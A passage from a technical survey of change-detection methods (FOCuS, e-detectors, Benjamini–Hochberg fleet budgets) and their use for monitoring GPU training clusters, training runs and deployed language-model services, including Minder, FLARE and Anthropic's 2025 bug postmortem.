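Three simulated streams illustrate the trade-off, with thresholds set for an ARL of 2,000. Gaussian FOCuS detected a plain shift of 0.25 faster than NP-FOCuS. With some readings moved up by 3, Gaussian FOCuS needed a higher threshold to keep the same ARL and became slower than NP-FOCuS. Gaussian FOCuS also missed a change that affected only the spread of the readings, but NP-FOCuS detected it.

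Counting discards the size of each reading. To detect a small shift in Gaussian noise, a count of readings above the median needs about 57% more readings than an average does. Counting at several levels recovers part of this loss. In simulations of six kinds of change, with 100 streams each, Gaussian FOCuS was best on the Gaussian shift and NP-FOCuS came second.

The theory behind NP-FOCuS still assumes independent readings. With f = 0.5 in Gaussian data, V for the count above the median is 2.3, so by the rough rule an ARL of one million falls to about 400. Two of the six simulated scenarios had strongly dependent readings. In one, a noisy sine wave whose amplitude shrank, NP-FOCuS detected the change consistently only after about 200 readings, while the other methods either raised false alarms or missed changes. NP-FOCuS seems to tolerate dependence better than the other methods, but an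 operator still has to calibrate it on dependent data.

### Calibration on healthy history

The most direct way to set a threshold is to replay healthy telemetry through the detector. Romano and colleagues generate many healthy series, each as long as the target ARL, either from a model or by resampling training data, and record the largest statistic in each. If alarm times are roughly geometric, a series of this length has an e⁻¹, or about 37%, chance of containing no alarm, so they choose the threshold that 37% of the series never reach. Shorter series also work, but a larger share of them should produce no alarm. For an ARL of one million and series of 100,000 readings, that share is about 90.5%.

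Resampling single readings would destroy the autocorrelation, so the operator should resample blocks of consecutive readings. Each block has to be much longer than the time over which readings stay correlated, and blocks of whole days or weeks also preserve the seasonal cycles. If the blocks begin at different times of day, the joins between them create jumps that weren't in the original data, which makes the threshold too high. Undetected faults in the history also raise the threshold.

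Replay adds delay only through the higher threshold it requires. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay for a small lasting shift. The main weakness is the limited variety of the history. Reshuffling the days in eight weeks of records cannot create a once-a-quarter disturbance that is missing from them. Pooling machines helps less than one might expect from the number of readings, because a network problem affects many machines at once. The 63 machines of the Lablup cluster produced about ten million readings of each metric in 55 days, but these readings amount to far fewer than 63 independent records.

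Romano and colleagues' work on optical cables has the same shortage. They tuned thresholds on 85 healthy series of 80 days each, aiming for false alarms in 1% of series. Since 1% of 85 is less than one series, the threshold depends on the one or two most extreme series.

### E-detectors

Calibration works only if the future resembles the healthy history. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) instead assumes a limit on healthy readings and proves a lower bound on the ARL for any noise within that limit.

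The method comes from testing hypotheses by betting, which *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the stream is healthy. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the claim is true, so a large gain is evidence against the claim. The gambler's money over time is called a *wealth process*.

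One gambler could test whether the stream was healthy from the start. To find a change at an unknown time, an e-detector uses many:

1. Before each reading, a new gambler joins with one dollar.
2. All gamblers bet the same fraction of their money that the reading will be high.
3. The reading multiplies everyone's money by the same factor L.
4. The detector adds up the money of all gamblers and raises an alarm when the total reaches A.

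The detector only has to store the total M. After each reading, the new total is L × (M + 1), where the 1 is the dollar staked by the newest gambler.

The ARL is at least A because no gambler gains on average while the stream is healthy. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of dollars paid in. One dollar is paid in per reading, so this is also the expected number of readings up to the alarm, which is the ARL. Since the total at the alarm is at least A, the ARL is at least A.

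As an example, let each reading x be the share of requests that failed in ten seconds, and suppose that a healthy service has an expected share of at most 2%. Shin and colleagues' formula for readings between 0 and 1 gives

L = 1 + b(x/0.02 − 1),

where b is the fraction that the gamblers bet, between 0 and 1. If the expected value of x is at most 0.02, the expected value of L is at most 1. The table uses b = 0.2.

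| Reading | Failed requests | Factor L | Total money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.4 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 4% | 1.2 | 9.00 |

After reading 5, the gambler who joined just before reading 3 has the most money, $2.18. The total of $9 is far below an A of one million.

The delay depends on the size of the bet, b. Suppose each reading covers 100 independent requests and a fault raises the failure rate to 5%. The total takes about 56 readings to grow to a million with b = 0.2, and about 18 with b = 0.95. A CUSUM that uses the exact distributions before and after the change would take about 8 or 9. The e-detector is slower because its guarantee covers every distribution with the same limit on the mean, including much noisier ones.

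The operator doesn't have to guess the best b, because an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. Splitting each dollar equally among ten bet sizes reduces the total by at most a factor of ten compared with using only the best of them. In this example, that delays the alarm by about three readings if one of the sizes is close to the best b. Using the largest of the ten totals instead of their average would break the guarantee.

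Shin and colleagues also compared delays on simulated yes-or-no readings whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. The worst average delay was 91 readings for a CUSUM that used the true new rate and 124 for a GLR test, with the e-detector in between. The e-detector used its guaranteed threshold, while the other two needed simulation to find theirs. An ARL of 500 is very short for telemetry, so these results are weak evidence about delays at an ARL of one million.

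### What an e-detector still assumes

Shin and colleagues do not require independent readings, but autocorrelation can still make their detector less sensitive. The expected value of each reading must stay below the limit *given all earlier readings*. In a stream with f = 0.5, a reading that is 3 standard deviations high raises the expected value of the next one by 1.5. To allow for this, the limit has to be 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline, and the detector then misses any smaller shift. Cycles have the same effect, because the limit has to cover the busiest hour. Subtracting a profile and betting on prediction errors can reduce the problem, but the guarantee then depends on the model used for the profile and predictions.

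The example also works only for readings with a known range. Latency has no natural maximum, but an operator can instead monitor the share of requests that take longer than two seconds, which is always between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues list other betting schemes that work for heavy-tailed readings, including one that tolerates arbitrary corruption of a small fraction of the data.

An e-detector also limits the risk of an early false alarm. The expected total after m healthy readings is at most m, so the chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/A. With an A of 864,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first day is at most 1%.

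This bound does not extend to later days, because a long ARL does not limit the local false-alarm probability. In an extreme case from Shin and colleagues, the gamblers never bet, so the total equals the number of readings and the alarm comes at exactly reading A. Restarting the e-detector every day would limit the risk to 1% each day, but evidence of a slow fault would then have only one day to accumulate.

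### When the healthy level is unknown

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes the need to specify a healthy range and the direction of the change. The method runs a separate e-detector against every possible constant distribution and uses the smallest total. It raises an alarm only when that total reaches A, which means no single distribution explains the whole stream well. The ARL is still at least A, and the m/A bound still holds.

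In the simulations, a Gaussian stream shifted after 500 readings and A was 1,000. The comparison method repeatedly computes ranges that should contain the mean and checks whether they conflict.

| Size of shift | Theoretical benchmark | Non-partitioned e-detector | Repeated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The experiment tests only large shifts and does not cover slow faults. Like the GLR test for an unknown baseline, the method also needs a long healthy period before the change. Computation is also an obstacle. The exact version updates every start time after each reading, so its total work grows with the square of the number of readings. FOCuS solved this problem for the GLR test.

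Most of the theory assumes that readings before the change are independent and come from one distribution. An appendix covers one kind of dependence, where readings are 0 or 1 and each depends only on the one before. This fits the earlier persistence example, in which 1% of healthy readings exceed a limit and each exceedance has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The detector does not require either figure, and its ARL is at least A despite the clustering. It tests for a change in how often exceedances begin or how long they last. If the dependence extends over several readings, the guarantee no longer applies.

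*Conformal test martingales* don't assume any particular distribution. They compare each new reading with all earlier ones and compute how unusual its rank is. If the order of the readings carries no information, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on the ranks. Shin and colleagues show that the gambler's wealth can also be used in an e-detector. But autocorrelation and daily cycles are patterns in the order, so the wealth can grow on raw telemetry without any fault, and the method is better suited to prediction errors. It also has to detect a fault fairly soon, because faulty readings join the comparison group and make later ones seem less unusual.

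### Dividing an alarm budget among thousands of streams

An operator of 10,000 streams can set a false-alarm budget for the whole fleet and divide it among the streams, not necessarily equally. Suppose the budget is one false alarm a day and 100 of the streams are step times, which matter most. The table compares an equal split with one that gives half the budget to the step times. The delays are for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.2 on independent readings.

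| Streams | False alarms allowed per day | ARL of each stream | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, equal shares | 1 | 86 million | 910 |
| 100 step times | 0.5 | 1.7 million | 720 |
| 9,900 other streams | 0.5 | 171 million | 950 |

The unequal division detects slow steps about 20% sooner and delays the other alarms by 4%. The budget holds even when the streams are dependent, as long as each stream has the stated average run length (ARL).

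E-detectors can also pool evidence from the whole fleet. The average of the 10,000 totals is an e-detector if each healthy stream's expected reading stays below its limit given the past of every stream, not just its own. This condition allows any dependence between simultaneous readings, but an overloaded network switch can violate it by slowing one machine now and its neighbour a minute later. If the condition holds, raising an alarm when the average reaches A gives the fleet an ARL of at least A. Such an alarm can reveal a fault that affects many machines slightly, but it does not identify them.

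To choose which streams to investigate, the operator can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With K streams, the operator ranks the totals from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth total is at least KA/k. The operator then flags the top k streams. Each wrongly flagged stream makes up a share 1/k of the flags, and 1/k is at most that stream's total divided by KA. Since a healthy total averages at most the number of readings so far, the expected share of false flags is at most

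readings so far / A.

With 8,640 readings a day and an A of 86,400, this share is at most 10% after one day. A single faulty stream has to reach a total of 864 million to be flagged, but 100 streams with the same fault need only 8.64 million each. Because the totals grow exponentially, the shared fault takes about 22% fewer readings to flag.

The bound weakens as monitoring continues. To keep it at 10% after 30 days, A has to be 30 times as large, so detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 170 more readings. No detector with a finite ARL can limit the share of false flags forever, because on a completely healthy fleet it eventually flags something, and all the flags are then false.

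The rule works under any dependence between streams if the operator checks the totals at fixed times. If the data determine when to check, the rule needs the same condition on the past of every stream as the fleet average does.

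## Detectors in use on training clusters and deployed models

A training job runs on many machines that do nearly the same work, so a cluster monitor can use the healthy machines as a baseline for a faulty one, which is impossible with a single stream. A deployed model rarely has such a baseline, and often nobody knows whether its answers were right. In both settings, designers mostly report precision or accuracy on a set of known faults, and seldom report an average run length (ARL).

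### Why one slow machine delays the whole job

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the delay to how a job divides its work. The simplest division gives each GPU a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The GPUs combine their gradients at the end of every step, so none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers place successive layers on different GPUs, forming a pipeline, and often divide single layers among several GPUs as well. A slow GPU then delays the GPUs that share its layers, that group delays the rest of its pipeline, and the pipeline delays every other copy of the model.

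Because the machines in a job wait for one another at each step, the job's step time is roughly that of its slowest machine. If each of 128 machines is slow in 1% of steps, independently of the others, 72% of steps contain at least one slow machine. An intermittent fault with a low duty cycle on each machine can therefore look like a lasting slowdown of the job. Step time also can't identify the machine responsible, because all the machines take equally long once waiting is included.

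A fault on one machine can also affect other measurements across a whole job. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues) describes a 128-machine job at ByteDance in which the link between one machine's components slowed from 800 to 500 Mbps. That machine's network buffer filled up, and network throughput fell from 6.5 to 4.9 Gbps on every machine in the job. Several teams took 40 minutes to find the cause. The clearest sign was a surge in packets from the faulty machine signaling others to pause sending, but the engineers had not checked that metric promptly.

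Lin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding waiting time from their measurements. For a transfer between GPUs, they count only the time after the last participant has started, which gives something closer to a separate reading for each machine.

### How common slow faults are

Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 training jobs run at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. To simulate each job without slow workers, they replaced the duration of each computation with the average for operations of the same kind, and the duration of each transfer with the median, then replayed the job with its operations in their original order. They used the median for transfers because a few very long ones would have distorted the average.

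By this measure, 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they could have, and the worst wasted 45% of their allocated resources. Lablup cites a total loss of 10.4% of GPU-hours from the same study. Many delays arose because engineers had divided the layers unevenly, some batches contained longer texts than others, or Python paused at different times on different machines to free memory. Faulty hardware was not a major cause, and larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

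Lablup also reports that Wu, Wang and colleagues, who developed the fail-slow detector Greyhound, found fail-slow faults in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, with an average delay of 34.59%. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower rate, with 57 sudden slowdowns among 3,047 jobs over three months on a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs at Ant Group.

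| Study | Jobs | What counts as slow | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | at least 128 GPUs | at least 10% slower than the simulated ideal | 42.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 512 to 1,024 GPUs | a fail-slow fault | 59% |
| Cui and colleagues | all sizes | a sudden slowdown that a team reported | about 1.9% |

The percentages measure different things. Lin and colleagues' simulation counts every imbalance, including unnoticed ones, while the Ant Group figure leaves out slowdowns that no team reported. The clusters also differ. At ByteDance, large jobs did not share servers, and the network had spare capacity and was tuned to prevent congestion. A shared cluster without those precautions would probably have more network faults.

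The cause of a slowdown affects which detector will work. Lin and colleagues found that most steps of an affected job were slow by similar amounts. An uneven division of layers slows a job from its first step, so only a baseline from outside the job's telemetry stream can reveal it. The same is true of a GPU that is slow from the start.

### Greyhound: changes in step time

Greyhound, first released in 2024 as FALCON, compares a job with its own past. According to Cui and colleagues, it records when each communication operation starts and uses Bayesian online change-point detection to find prolonged training steps. This method keeps a probability for every possible time since the last change. It therefore has no fixed window and can in principle detect both a sudden jump and a smaller, lasting shift.

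Wu and colleagues reported an accuracy of more than 99% on human-labelled slowdowns in a production cluster. Accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms when faults are rare. If one case in 100 is a real slowdown, a detector that never raises an alarm is also 99% accurate. A job with steps of 8.4 seconds completes about 10,300 steps a day, so an operator who wants at most one false alarm a day needs a false-alarm probability below one in 10,000 per step. A threshold on a Bayesian probability does not ensure that false-alarm probability unless the operator calibrates it on healthy runs.

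The method also shares the weakness of other constant-level detectors on slow ramps, which it may split into a series of small steps.

### Minder: comparison with other machines

ByteDance had run Minder on its training jobs for more than a year when Deng and colleagues described it. Minder compares machines in the same job with one another, because they should show similar readings at any given time. A fixed limit is harder to set because the healthy level depends on the job. A GPU temperature of 70°C may be normal in one job and a sign of a fault in another.

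Every eight minutes or so, Minder retrieves the last 15 minutes of per-second readings from all machines in a job. It then works through the metrics in order of how well they revealed past faults:

1. It cuts the readings of one metric into overlapping windows of eight seconds. A small neural network, trained to reproduce ordinary windows, removes some of the noise.
2. For each machine, it adds up the distances between that machine's window and the windows of all the others. The machine with the largest total becomes a candidate if its score, adjusted for the size of the job, exceeds a limit.
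3. It moves the window forward by one second and repeats the comparison. If the same machine remains the candidate for four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. Otherwise it goes on to the next metric.

After an alarm, the cluster software removes the machine, and the job restarts from a recent checkpoint on a replacement.

Deng and colleagues report an average reaction time of 3.6 seconds for Minder, but this covers only fetching and processing the data. The alarm comes roughly 4 to 12 minutes after the fault begins, because the fault has to last four minutes and the next scheduled check may then be up to eight minutes away.

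Deng and colleagues collected 150 confirmed faults over nine months, from jobs that ran on 4 to more than 1,500 machines. They trained the neural networks on the first three months of data and tested Minder on the rest. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faults for which Minder named the right machine.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Minder | 90.4% | 88.3% |
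| Minder without the four-minute rule | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| Statistical distance instead of neural networks | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Removing the four-minute rule roughly triples the number of false alarms per correct alarm, from 0.11 to 0.32. A persistence threshold normally reduces recall, but this one increased it, probably because Deng and colleagues counted an alarm for the wrong machine as a missed fault. Without the threshold, brief noise on a healthy machine could trigger such an alarm before the faulty machine stood out.

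These results are consistent with the earlier comparison between persistence rules and averages, because Deng and colleagues did not test an average over four minutes. A shift of one standard deviation has a strength of 2.8 in a window of eight independent readings and 15.5 when averaged over 240 readings. Minder requires the machine to stand out in every short window, so it cannot use most of the evidence it has collected, and it never raises an alarm for a machine that runs slowly for three minutes in every ten.

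Deng and colleagues chose four minutes because most abnormal periods before a job halted lasted longer. They also write that they rarely saw gradual degradation before a fault, but their faults came mainly from jobs that had stopped, and a search for differences within eight seconds is poorly suited to detecting slow change. On the Lablup cluster, one GPU's memory deteriorated over 55 days before the machine lost contact with the GPU.

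Peer comparison cancels anything that affects all machines equally, such as a checkpoint or a new phase of training. With 128 machines it adds very little noise, because the average of 127 peers is nearly exact. With four machines it increases the noise variance by a third. Small groups also limit how far a machine can stand out. An ordinary z-score, which is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation, can never exceed

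(n − 1)/√n

in a group of n machines, because a very large reading also increases the standard deviation. For four machines this maximum is 1.5, while for 1,500 machines it is 38.7. An operator who uses z-scores therefore cannot apply the same limit to jobs of every size.

Minder fails when too many machines change together. Deng and colleagues give the example of a network switch that restarts and disconnects 32 of 600 machines. The disturbance spreads through the job within milliseconds, so the disconnected machines are hard to tell from the rest in per-second readings. Such events made up less than 1% of faults in their cluster. In a test on four machines with readings every millisecond, Minder did identify two faulty network adapters at once.

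None of these results gives a false-alarm rate over time. Minder checks each job about 180 times a day. If each check of a healthy job had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the job would lose a healthy machine about every five and a half days. Precision on confirmed faults cannot show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that.

### FLARE: comparison with earlier jobs

Cui and colleagues distinguish sudden slowdowns, which they call fail-slow, from performance regressions, which are lasting slowdowns caused by software changes. Over the same three months, the Ant Group cluster had 78 regressions. A regression may be present from the first step and affect every machine, so Greyhound's comparison with the past and Minder's comparison with peers may both miss it.

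FLARE detects sudden slowdowns by measuring how quickly a job consumes training data and comparing throughput between steps. Cui and colleagues did not evaluate this part because it resembles earlier systems. They tested how FLARE detects regressions, which it does by comparing a job with healthy jobs that used the same training software at a similar scale.

One of the streams it uses is the delay between the CPU submitting a task to the GPU and the GPU starting it. In a healthy job, the CPU works ahead and tasks wait in a queue. If something holds up the CPU, the queue empties and each new task starts almost at once, so unusually short delays are a sign of a problem.

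FLARE compares the whole distribution of these delays with distributions from healthy jobs, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of values has to move to match the other. It raises an alarm if this distance exceeds the largest distance between any two of the healthy distributions. It also raises an alarm if its records of major GPU operations do not account for too large a share of a step.

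In one job on 256 GPUs, a developer had left on a timer that forced the GPUs to wait for one another. The slowdown was too small to notice in the throughput, but the distribution of delays had clearly shifted. Removing the timer increased the MFU from 41.4% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 2.66%.

Cui and colleagues tested FLARE on 113 jobs from one week. It identified nine real regressions and raised two false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1.9% among healthy jobs. With so few jobs, the 95% interval for this rate runs from about 0.2% to 6.8%. Both false alarms came from unusual jobs. One processed images of different sizes, which spread the work unevenly, and the other kept part of its model on CPUs. They then adjusted the limits for these job types and report that the false alarms have not recurred.

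A limit set at the largest distance among past healthy jobs depends heavily on the number of those jobs. If the distances were independent draws from one distribution, a new healthy job would exceed the limit about once in 21 times with 20 past jobs, and about once in 201 times with 200. Jobs of a new type can exceed it much more often. FLARE therefore only reports possible regressions, without stopping jobs, and it needs new reference data after a major change in model design.

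### Simpler monitors and human inspection

ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, applies its fivefold limits on loss and gradient norm to single readings. Of the four systems, Minder depends most on fixed windows, since it combines eight-second windows with a fixed persistence threshold. Only Greyhound learns the relevant length of time from the data. FLARE doesn't have to choose one for regressions because it compares distributions from different jobs.

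At Amazon, Liu and colleagues combine continuous monitoring with offline tests, which run on machines outside a job and are designed to find slow machines that standard network and stress tests miss. They report up to 70% better training-step efficiency and a fall in the variation between runs from 20% to 1%. These results are for the whole programme of detection and repair, so they can't be used to judge the detector's accuracy separately from the benefits of better maintenance.

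Some teams leave it to developers to decide when to intervene. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek models, describes a dashboard that records loss, gradient norm, MFU and several measures of ability every 500 training steps, including a "syntax health score" on 200 programming problems. A lasting decline in that score may prompt a developer to pause training and inspect the data. At that rate, detecting a shift of one standard deviation at a strength of 5 takes 25 readings, or 12,500 steps, so recording more often would help more than a better detector would.

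### Predicting which training runs will fail

Loss curves and rewards are harder to monitor than machine speed because they change throughout a healthy run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could recognise failing runs in advance. They matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures included collapsing rewards, jumps in loss from which the run did not recover, and runaway growth in KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point.

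In the first test, each monitor used a stretch of the run equal to 10% of its planned length to estimate how likely the run was to fail. The stretch ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned length before the failure. The table gives the probability that a monitor rated a randomly chosen failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one, where 0.50 is chance.

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
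|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN, a curve-fitting network | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The language models also received the run's settings, description and code, but they did no better than decision trees that used only statistics of the curves, with differences within the margin of error. LC-PFN was among the best methods for predicting healthy loss curves but could not recognise failures at all.

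The second test is closer to actual monitoring. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of its length and could raise at most one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using separate data so that about one healthy run in five would trigger a false alarm. The table shows savings averaged over all failed runs and losses averaged over all healthy runs, both as shares of a run's full compute budget.

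| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on loss spikes | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, failure soon | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Decision trees, failure at any later time | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
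| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

None of the monitors that Zhao and colleagues compared caught half the failures. They excluded a limit on KL divergence, which caught 51%, because they had used KL divergence to identify 38 of the failures. The decision trees did best, with a 95% interval from 32% to 51%, which overlaps with the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trees' median lead time was surprisingly long, at 60% of a run. An alarm that early is unlikely to be a reaction to the failure itself, and the trees may have learned which kinds of curve tend to end in failure.

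The last two columns show whether it would pay to stop runs automatically. If a share p of runs fails, the decision trees save 0.20p of a run's budget and lose 0.17(1 − p). The savings are larger only if p exceeds

0.17/(0.20 + 0.17) = 46%.

The figure is 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 75% for the limit on loss spikes. Even in this test, where a third of the runs failed, every monitor would have wasted more compute than it saved. An alarm that only prompts an engineer to look wastes much less, but most alarms would still be false when failures are rare. If one run in 20 fails, about nine in ten alarms from the decision trees would be false.

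The one-in-five false-alarm rate also applies to a whole run with only a few checks. For four independent checks, it corresponds to 5.4% per check. A monitor that tested every one of 10,000 steps would need a rate of about 2 in 100,000 per step for the same overall rate. Zhao and colleagues did not include a CUSUM or a GLR test, so their results do not show how well a detector that accumulates evidence would perform. The results do suggest that the ordinary training log often contains little warning, in which case no detector could do much better.

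*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) documents another source of false alarms. Its monitor tracks an estimate of how many independent directions a model uses to represent text internally. In each of three repetitions, it detected a learning rate that was too high, duplicated data and a change of subject matter within 10 to 60 steps. But it also raised a false alarm on the healthy run each time, even with limits of 12 to 20 standard deviations. In a second version, it raised false alarms on two of the three healthy runs.

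The healthy runs differed only in their random starting values, but one averaged 814.2 on this measure and the other two averaged 812.9 and 813.1. The standard deviation within a run was 0.5, so the first run was about 2.4 standard deviations above the others for its whole length. In a window of 50 independent readings, that offset has a strength of 17. An operator who takes the baseline from earlier runs has to measure the variation between healthy runs, and three runs are too few for that.

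### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Faults in deployed models can be intermittent and hard to measure. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three bugs that degraded some answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | fix from 4 September |
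| A faulty setting corrupted some output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | withdrawn on 2 September |
| A compiler error affected the choice of words | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | withdrawn from 4 September |

The first bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. Initially it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The errors clustered because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

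The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the answer. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. The third bug came from an error in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's TPU chips. It could drop the most probable next word from the model's options, and it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

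Anthropic gave several reasons for the late detection. Its evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation. When complaints rose on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day.

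The first bug was hard to detect from an overall quality score. Suppose a healthy model passes 90% of a set of test prompts, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 0.72 percentage points, or 0.024 standard deviations of a single result. Reaching a strength of 5 then takes (5/0.024)², or about 43,000 test prompts. Anthropic would have needed about 1,800 prompts a day to detect the bug within the 24 days before it became worse. When 16% of requests are misrouted, about 110 prompts in total are enough.

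Separating the results by server would help far more. If all test prompts sent to the wrong kind of server fail, a handful of prompts per server is enough to reveal the problem. Minder gains the same advantage by comparing machines. Real misrouted answers were often only somewhat worse, so both methods would need more data, but comparing servers would keep its advantage.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its production systems, and tools that help engineers investigate user reports without weakening privacy. It also began testing for unexpected characters before each release.

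### What to measure without labels

Most answers from a deployed model are never labeled right or wrong, so operators have to rely on other telemetry streams.

Scheduled test prompts have known answers, so they provide labels for a small, artificial sample of traffic. Easy prompts are the most efficient for detecting rare, severe faults. If a healthy model fails one prompt in 1,000 and a fault makes 0.8% of requests fail, a CUSUM on the failures needs about 1,200 prompts to detect the fault, with one false alarm per million prompts on average. With prompts that the healthy model fails 10% of the time, it needs more than 40,000. Harder prompts are still necessary, because a slight loss of ability may not affect easy ones.

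Output statistics cover all the traffic and include answer length, refusals, syntax errors and unexpected alphabets. Rare symptoms can be very informative. Suppose a healthy model uses characters from the wrong alphabet in one answer in 100,000, and a bug increases this to one in 1,000. A CUSUM that tracks this symptom accumulates the same evidence in about 3,800 answers as a general quality score would in millions, because 99.9% of answers remain good. But the operator has to think of the symptom before the fault occurs.

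Token probabilities, which a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, can change before the text itself does, because a small change in probability seldom alters a particular answer. User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. If a service normally receives 100 complaints a day, an increase to 150 reaches a strength of 4.7 after one day, while an increase to 110 takes about 26 days to reach 5. These figures assume that people complain independently, but one popular post can prompt many complaints on the same afternoon.

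All of these streams can also change when nothing is wrong. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) measures how often this happens with programs that AI agents wrote for video games and other tasks. Its monitor records the range of general statistics during normal operation and raises an alarm when a later value falls outside that range. The next table shows how often two versions of the monitor raised an alarm in *Seaquest*. A program counts as working if it kept at least half its performance after conditions changed.

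| What the monitor uses | Failing programs | Working programs, new conditions | Unchanged conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statistics only | 94% | 71% | 2.6% |
| Count of successes only | 65% | 10% | 0.9% |

The general statistics detected nearly every failure but rarely distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. The success count was more selective but missed a third of the failures. Together they raised an alarm for 97% of failing programs and 73% of working ones. The low false-alarm rate under unchanged conditions therefore poorly predicts how often an operator will see false alarms after harmless changes in traffic.

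Adding healthy reference games mainly reduced false alarms. With 5, 10 and 20 reference games, the monitor raised an alarm in 9%, 6% and 3% of unchanged games, respectively. The monitor compared each game once with a fixed range, so a 3% rate would mean a false alarm about every 33 games.

### Tests for silent changes and for harm

A customer who uses a model through an online service may not know whether the provider has replaced or compressed it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin test for such changes by sending the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then comparing the two samples of answers with a measure based on string similarity. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, meaning that it detected the typical change about three-quarters of the time. They found that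 11 of 31 services for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published models.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single output token and compare the average log probabilities of tokens at different times. The method detected changes as small as one further training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the service returns token probabilities. It also detects changes too small for users to notice, so after an alarm someone still has to check whether the answers are worse.

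Repeating either comparison does not make it a sequential test. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability, run daily, gives a false alarm about every 20 days. To limit the lifetime risk of a false alarm, the operator would again have to divide that risk among the tests or use a wealth process like those behind e-detectors.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provides such a guarantee for harmful changes. Its method computes one range for the model's error rate before deployment and another for its error rate in use. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, both ranges contain the true error rates throughout monitoring. The method raises an alarm only when the bottom of the in-use range exceeds the top of the earlier range by more than a tolerance the operator sets. With the probability set at 95%, the chance that an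 increase within the tolerance ever causes an alarm should therefore be at most 5%, however long monitoring continues.

The tolerance makes detection slower. Suppose the earlier error rate is known to be 10%, and a fault increases it to 15%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, only three of the five points count as evidence of harm. Reaching the same strength of evidence then takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many labelled answers as it would with no tolerance. The method can use labels that arrive late or cover only some of the answers, but the labelled answers have to be representative of the rest. Answers that users complain about are not representative, because users rarely report good ones.

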